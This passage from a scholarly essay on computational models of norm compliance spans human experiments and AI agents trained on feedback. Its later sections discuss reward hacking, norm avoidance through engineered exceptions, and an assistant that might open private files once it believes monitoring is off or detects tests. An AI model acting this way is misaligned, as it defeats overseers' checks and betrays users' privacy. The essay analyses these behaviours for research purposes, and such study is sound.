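To find out who would comply regardless of others, the experimenters asked further participants what they would do in five cases, from almost nobody else waiting to almost everybody waiting. In two sets of these experiments combined, about 23% chose to wait in every case. When the cases varied how many people disapproved of jumping the light, 22% waited in all of them. Gächter and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on intrinsic respect for rules. The figures are less decisive in the decision model, because a person would ignore what others do whether they valued following rules, acted on a stored value, or dismissed jumping the light without considering it.

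### Violations that do not come to mind

A 2017 experiment by Jonathan Phillips and Cushman gives the choice-set account some direct support. They described people in ordinary predicaments and asked participants whether various actions were possible. Some participants had to answer quickly, while others had time to reflect. The hurried participants more often called immoral actions impossible, even though nothing prevented the person in the story from doing them. When people first represent what could happen, they therefore seem to leave out some things they think should not happen.

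Two things weaken the link to norms. First, hurried participants were also more likely to call irrational actions impossible, so the effect may come from a general tendency to ignore options that are rarely worth taking. Second, participants were judging what somebody else could do. A person who calls theft impossible for a character in a story, perhaps meaning only that it isn't allowed, might still think of stealing when short of money.

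Morris, Phillips, Karen Huang and Cushman studied how options come to mind. In nine experiments with 3,972 participants, published in 2021, they found that people use stored values to draw up a rough shortlist with little effort, then plan more carefully to choose from it. Options that had done well in the past came to mind even when past success was irrelevant to the present task.

If norms work this way, the habit and choice-set accounts are harder to separate than the four-way scheme suggests. Punishment lowers the stored value of violating, which keeps violating off the shortlist. The agent then never tries it, so its stored value stays low. Even a flexible planner could keep complying when violating would be better, because it plans only over the options on the shortlist. In the example, an agent with Q(keep) = 2 would have worked out at once that keeping brings 10 if it had considered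 keeping. This suggests that simply mentioning the option could fix the problem.

The traffic-light task comes close to such a test by accident. Its payment questions, which lowered compliance by 12 points, asked what participants would earn by breaking the rule, so everyone who answered them had to consider that option. Some participants may not have thought of jumping the light before, while others may have misread the payments or given them more thought after the questions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Most participants still waited after answering the questions, so failing to think of breaking the rule explains little of their compliance. They may still have dismissed the option without weighing it.

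Morris and Cushman also cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the supposed victim was an accomplice, though some participants later said they had had doubts. In Milgram's first published version, 26 of 40 participants went on to the highest level. Many participants objected or asked to stop before the experimenter urged them on. Stopping was therefore not unthinkable for them, and if they went on, it was for some reason other than its absence from A.

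### Whether one vocabulary of value is enough

Critics might accept every experiment above and still doubt that T, Q, R and A explain all norm compliance. The most difficult case is conformity to other people's expectations. According to Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm on the condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they should. If they lose either belief, they may stop complying, even though what they were taught and what they fear haven't changed.

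Gächter and colleagues found much of this pattern among anonymous participants who faced no sanction. The share who waited at the light rose from 35.2% when few others disapproved of jumping it to 56.0% when nearly everyone did. It also rose from 28.5% to about 56% as the share of others who waited increased. Individuals differed widely. When asked about disapproval, 19% always waited, 29% never did, and 30% waited once disapproval passed some threshold. The answers of the remaining 22% showed no steady increase in waiting as disapproval rose.

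The best reply on behalf of the framework is that it can express conditional preferences without a new variable. What others think can be a feature of the state, and R can depend on it. Suppose that jumping the light gains a person 10 units but costs r in dislike of rule-breaking, plus k × b, where b is the share of others who disapprove. The person waits if

r + k × b > 10

Someone with r = 12 always waits, while someone with r = 2 and k = 4 never waits because the left side reaches only 6. Someone with r = 2 and k = 16 waits once more than half of the others disapprove. These invented numbers reproduce the three regular types in the data without changing R.

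The reply works, but if R may depend on anything a person notices, then saying "the norm changed R" rules out very little. Bicchieri's theory specifies which beliefs matter and predicts what will happen when they change. The framework is equally compatible with that prediction and its opposite.

Morris and Cushman give imitation no variable of its own. They can defend this because imitation is a way of acquiring behaviour and might work through any of the variables. Gächter and colleagues also let participants watch recordings of earlier players while doing the task. In that round, 77.2% of participants with no one to watch waited at the light. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered this by about eight percentage points, and six rule-breakers out of six lowered it to 55%. Watching only rule-followers made no significant difference. Someone who sees six players jump the light may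 learn that nothing bad follows (T), conclude that fewer people mind (a change in the state), or think of jumping for the first time (A). Only copying that involves no valuation would fall outside the model, and this experiment does not show that such copying occurs.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers an account that overlaps more with the framework. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she rejects the idea that humans inherit mental mechanisms specific to norms. She argues that normative behaviour depends partly on general learning processes shared with many other animals, and partly on explicit reasoning about rules, which children develop through conversation and other social interaction. The first part is compatible with stored values. But Heyes wants to explain enforcement and commentary as well as compliance, such as when people scold strangers who jump a queue or argue about whether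 the queue was fair. A model of why someone waits in line explains little of this behaviour, though Morris and Cushman never claimed that it would.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that Heyes leaves out affect, the feelings that go with norms, such as guilt, shame and indignation. A weaker form of this objection applies to Morris and Cushman's framework, which can represent a guilty conscience as a negative number in R. That may not be enough, because shame can also make a person avoid witnesses, and anger can narrow the options that come to mind. A modeller can represent these effects as changes in T or A, but the model does not explain why one feeling should produce several of these effects at once.

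Westra and Andrews go further and doubt that a single mechanism underlies norm psychology. They propose starting from patterns of conformity that a community maintains, and leaving open which psychological processes are involved. In their view, the processes behind these patterns probably differ between norms and between people, and some lie partly in the environment. Much of the evidence fits this view. Intuition seems to work differently for lying and for giving, and the people in the red-light study included unconditional rule-followers, conditional ones and violators.

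Morris and Cushman could accept nearly all of that, since they allow a norm to act on several variables at once and the mixture to differ between people. The two sides still disagree about whether value always enters the process. Morris and Cushman assume from the start that it does, whereas Westra and Andrews treat this as one possibility among several, to be settled norm by norm.

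## What the framework implies for artificial agents trained on feedback

Morris and Cushman took their model from computer science, but they write little about machines. In an ordinary learning program, the programmer writes the reward function, R, and the agent never changes it. The agent can learn what its actions lead to (T) and which of them have been rewarded (Q), but it can't come to find anything new rewarding, so internalization falls outside standard practice. Morris and Cushman make no claims about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, so everything below comes from other work or is an inference from the framework.

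*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), which Cushman co-wrote, points out that when people train learning programs with praise and blame, the results are often poor. The programs unlearn what they knew or pick up behaviour that their trainers fail to notice. Its explanation is that people use praise and blame largely to communicate, while the programs treat them as rewards to maximize.

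### Praise as a message

Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She could treat the praise as a reward to get more of, or as information about what her father knows or values. The table, which adapts an example from Ho and colleagues, shows why the difference matters once he stops praising her.

| What the daughter takes the praise to be | What changes | What she does when her father is away |
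| --- | --- | --- |
| A reward | T or Q: sharing brings praise | Stops sharing, at once if she plans and gradually if she acts from habit |
| Advice that sharing pays off, for instance in friends | Q: she adopts her father's estimate | Shares, unless experience shows that it doesn't pay |
| A sign that sharing is good in itself | R: she comes to value sharing | Shares, and may look for new ways to do it |

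An ordinary learning program can treat feedback only as reward, which causes trouble even while the teacher is present. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an owner who wants her dog, Fido, to follow a garden path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido understands the biscuits as "yes, that way", he ends up indoors. If he only wants biscuits, he walks forward, back and forward again, because each step back lets him earn another.

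Suppose the path is three steps long, each biscuit is worth 1, and a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for every step Fido has to wait. Going straight indoors is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever brings a biscuit every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. The owner could prevent this by giving biscuits only indoors. Scolding Fido for each backward step would also work if each scolding had a value to him below −0.71, but few owners would think to calculate that threshold.

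A learner that treats feedback as a message makes a different calculation. It considers each route that the owner might have in mind and asks how likely she would be to give this feedback if that were the route:

P(route | feedback) ∝ P(route) × the probability of the feedback on each step, given that route

The first reward for a step is good evidence about the route, but the tenth reward for the same step adds almost nothing, so the learner has no reason to go back for it.

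Ho and colleagues then had people train virtual dogs in three sets of experiments. Participants gave feedback on single steps, trained a dog programmed to improve over time, or trained dogs that learned from the feedback. In all three, they tended to give rewards in ways that suited a learner that reads rewards as messages, but that a learner that only maximizes biscuits could exploit. In the earlier experiments that the 2017 paper describes, people kept rewarding dogs that backtracked to collect more. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern for blame in *Punishment*. People expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates something.

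Rating a chatbot's answers is quite different from training a cartoon dog, but a rater who gives credit for each sensible-looking step is doing much the same thing as Fido's owner. A system that maximizes ratings could learn to produce such steps for their own sake.

### An agent that learns to reward itself

A machine could internalize a norm if its designer let feedback change R. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an agent of this kind. It moves around a grid of 25 squares, three blocked and one green. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and the caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes.

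Without the caregiver, an ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the green square. This was sensible given its rewards, since a four-step walk there used to yield a net reward of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 and now yielded −0.18. The agent's persistence was shallow, in the sense used earlier for people.

A second agent also had an internal social reward model, a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. When the caregiver left, the agent used these predictions as its reward and kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. Agents trained on grids with one obstacle could also keep learning when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner moved them to grids with five, where they did better than copies that had stopped learning. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached its goal, which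 required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. Agents with the internal model kept helping after the caregiver left, while agents without it stopped.

The second agent's deep persistence partly follows from how Rong and Kleiman-Weiner set up the training. The internal model learned only from the period when the caregiver was present. If it had kept learning, with the caregiver's silence counted as a reward of zero, its predictions would have faded just as Q does. The agent is an internalizer because it treats absent feedback as missing information. Children may well do the same, but this is built into the simulation, so the simulation doesn't explain how they come to do it.

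A learned reward can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had found loops of movement that the faulty model scored highly, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

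Internalizing feedback is safe only if the learner has first worked out what the feedback meant. More data would not have solved Fido's problem, because even a perfect internal model of when his owner gives biscuits would reward every forward step, and Fido would keep pacing up and down the path long after she had left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a similar difficulty. A human caregiver might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, which would teach it that moving boulders was the goal.

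Morris and Cushman compare their agent with language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the language model. The two are similar, but developers normally release the language model with fixed weights and without the reward model. It then keeps behaving as trained because nothing is updating it. Continued compliance needs explaining in people, but in a model that has stopped learning, it is not evidence of internalization.

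### Agents that infer the norms around them

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) had agents learn norms by watching others, without praise or punishment. The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they eat apples, have territories and depend on a river that somebody must keep clean. Each agent assumes that the others share norms and infers them from the others' behavior, especially when the others act against their own interests.

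For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 5% chance of a norm against taking apples from a neighbour's territory. It expects others to walk past such apples 90% of the time if the norm exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees somebody walk past, the odds of the norm triple. After six such observations, the agent is about 97% sure. (These numbers are invented, but the agents update their beliefs by the same rule, Bayes' theorem.)

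The agent then plans with an adjusted reward:

R′ = R − Σ P(norm) × C(norm), summing over the norms that it would be violating

R stands for the agent's own interests, P(norm) for its confidence that the norm holds, and C(norm) for how much the agent minds breaking it. To keep the planning manageable, the agents in the experiments either obeyed every norm they were sure enough of or sampled a set of norms and obeyed those for a while.

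A newcomer who watched three experienced agents learned most of the five norms they followed, out of 68 candidates, within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that habit-like learning had needed. But the newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody held. On average, it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For instance, newcomers concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. They had never seen anyone move about then, because the others always cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

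These agents learn what the norms are, but the programmer sets C, which determines how much they care about following them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that learning to care matters less for machines than for people, because designers can often build machines that want to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also allow for agents that comply strategically to avoid punishment, as in the planning account. An agent with a high C resembles the person described earlier who values following norms as such, including arbitrary ones. Groups of agents that started with no shared norms converged on some, many of which served no purpose.

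The designs should behave very differently if everyone else stopped complying. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent would keep complying, because its internal reward doesn't depend on what others do. An agent in the orchard would lose confidence in the norm and eventually drop it, much as Bicchieri expects people to. Something like this happened when Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones over several generations. Agents sometimes gave up on long tasks such as cleaning the river, which gave the others less evidence that the task was obligatory, and eventually the whole group forgot its obligations.

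### Norms that planners miss or get round

By 2026, researchers were testing norm compliance in planners built on large language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing about norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded, on 550 simulated everyday scenes. The model saw each scene from the viewpoint of someone in it and wrote a plan for an ordinary task. The plan could complete the task while either following or breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention, such as waiting in a queue or staying out of a private room.

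Without a cue, the plans achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. For washing used dishes, compliance rose from zero to 42.7%.

A sentence in the instructions is unlikely to have given a model new values, so a gap in R is probably not the main reason for the low starting figure. The models also don't seem to be simply doing whatever the instructions mention, because Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when Zhao and colleagues gave it a description of the relevant people and objects that mentioned no norm. Supplying five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. These results suggest that the model has a problem with S, the situations it distinguishes, and often missed the details that made a norm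 relevant. The choice-set account holds that people may comply because they don't think of violating a norm, but these planners often seem to have broken norms because they didn't consider the compliant action.

An agent that recognises a norm may still get round it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late, so it makes itself late by waiting at a stop for extra passengers, and then speeds. In another, a version of Pac-Man forbids the player to eat ghosts except in self-defence beside an orange one. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

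Neither agent breaks a rule as written, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. In the decision model, the tram plans to reach a state where the penalty in R no longer applies. Giving an agent a strong dislike of breaking norms therefore doesn't prevent norm avoidance, and may encourage it. A tram that disliked the danger of speeding wouldn't have this reason to make itself late.

Alcaraz proposes a strict ranking of the agent's aims. The agent first minimizes norm violations, then avoids acting against norms that it has itself suspended by triggering an exception, and only then pursues reward. It counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. In six small test cases, a policy that only maximized reward behaved correctly once, while three versions of the ranking did so four, five and six times. These results are preliminary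 because Alcaraz designed both the cases and the remedies. The method also needs an explicit list of norms and exceptions, which would be hard to write for the unspoken norms in NormAct.

### What good behaviour under observation can show

Suppose an AI assistant with access to a company's files never opens the personal ones while someone is checking. It might expect a penalty (T), have a low stored value for opening them because of its training (Q), value privacy (R), or never consider opening them (A). Its observed behavior would be the same in each case.

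The accounts differ in how easily compliance can be undone, which suggests some tests. Experimenters could convince the assistant that nobody is checking, train it further without the penalty, or mention the option of opening the files. They could also make it open the files many times without consequences before giving it a free choice. They could run each test on an identical copy of the assistant, which is impossible with people.

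Convincing the assistant that nobody is checking may be the hardest part. In 2025, researchers found that leading language models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model that complies only to avoid a penalty might therefore behave well even in the supposedly private condition and appear to have internalized the norm. Suspecting that someone is checking could be enough, as it was for the money-splitting planner with a valuable reputation to protect.

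### Models without separate parts

These tests are easiest to interpret if the assistant has a separate T, Q, R and A. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents plan with an explicit T and R. But many training methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to high reward, and don't require the agent to store its own reward function or its beliefs about consequences. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid agents learned by such a method, which developers have also used for RLHF. A language model trained this way may contain something that works like a value or an expectation of punishment, but the method doesn't guarantee that it does, or that the two are separate.

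Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe norm-following without making reward central. They model both people and language models as completing patterns, producing what would plausibly come next given their situation and role. On this view, a cue in NormAct works by changing the pattern the model continues. Part of their case was that the most powerful systems had learned by imitating human language rather than through reinforcement learning. That is out of date, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. But training still starts with imitation, so pattern completion may explain much of what these models do.

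The four accounts can still describe how a model's behaviour responds to an intervention, whatever is going on inside it. If the assistant starts opening personal files as soon as someone tells it that logging is off, the obvious explanation is that it had left them alone because it expected a penalty for opening them. Under the pattern-completion view, the assistant may instead be following a pattern from stories, where a remark that nobody is watching often signals that a character is about to misbehave.
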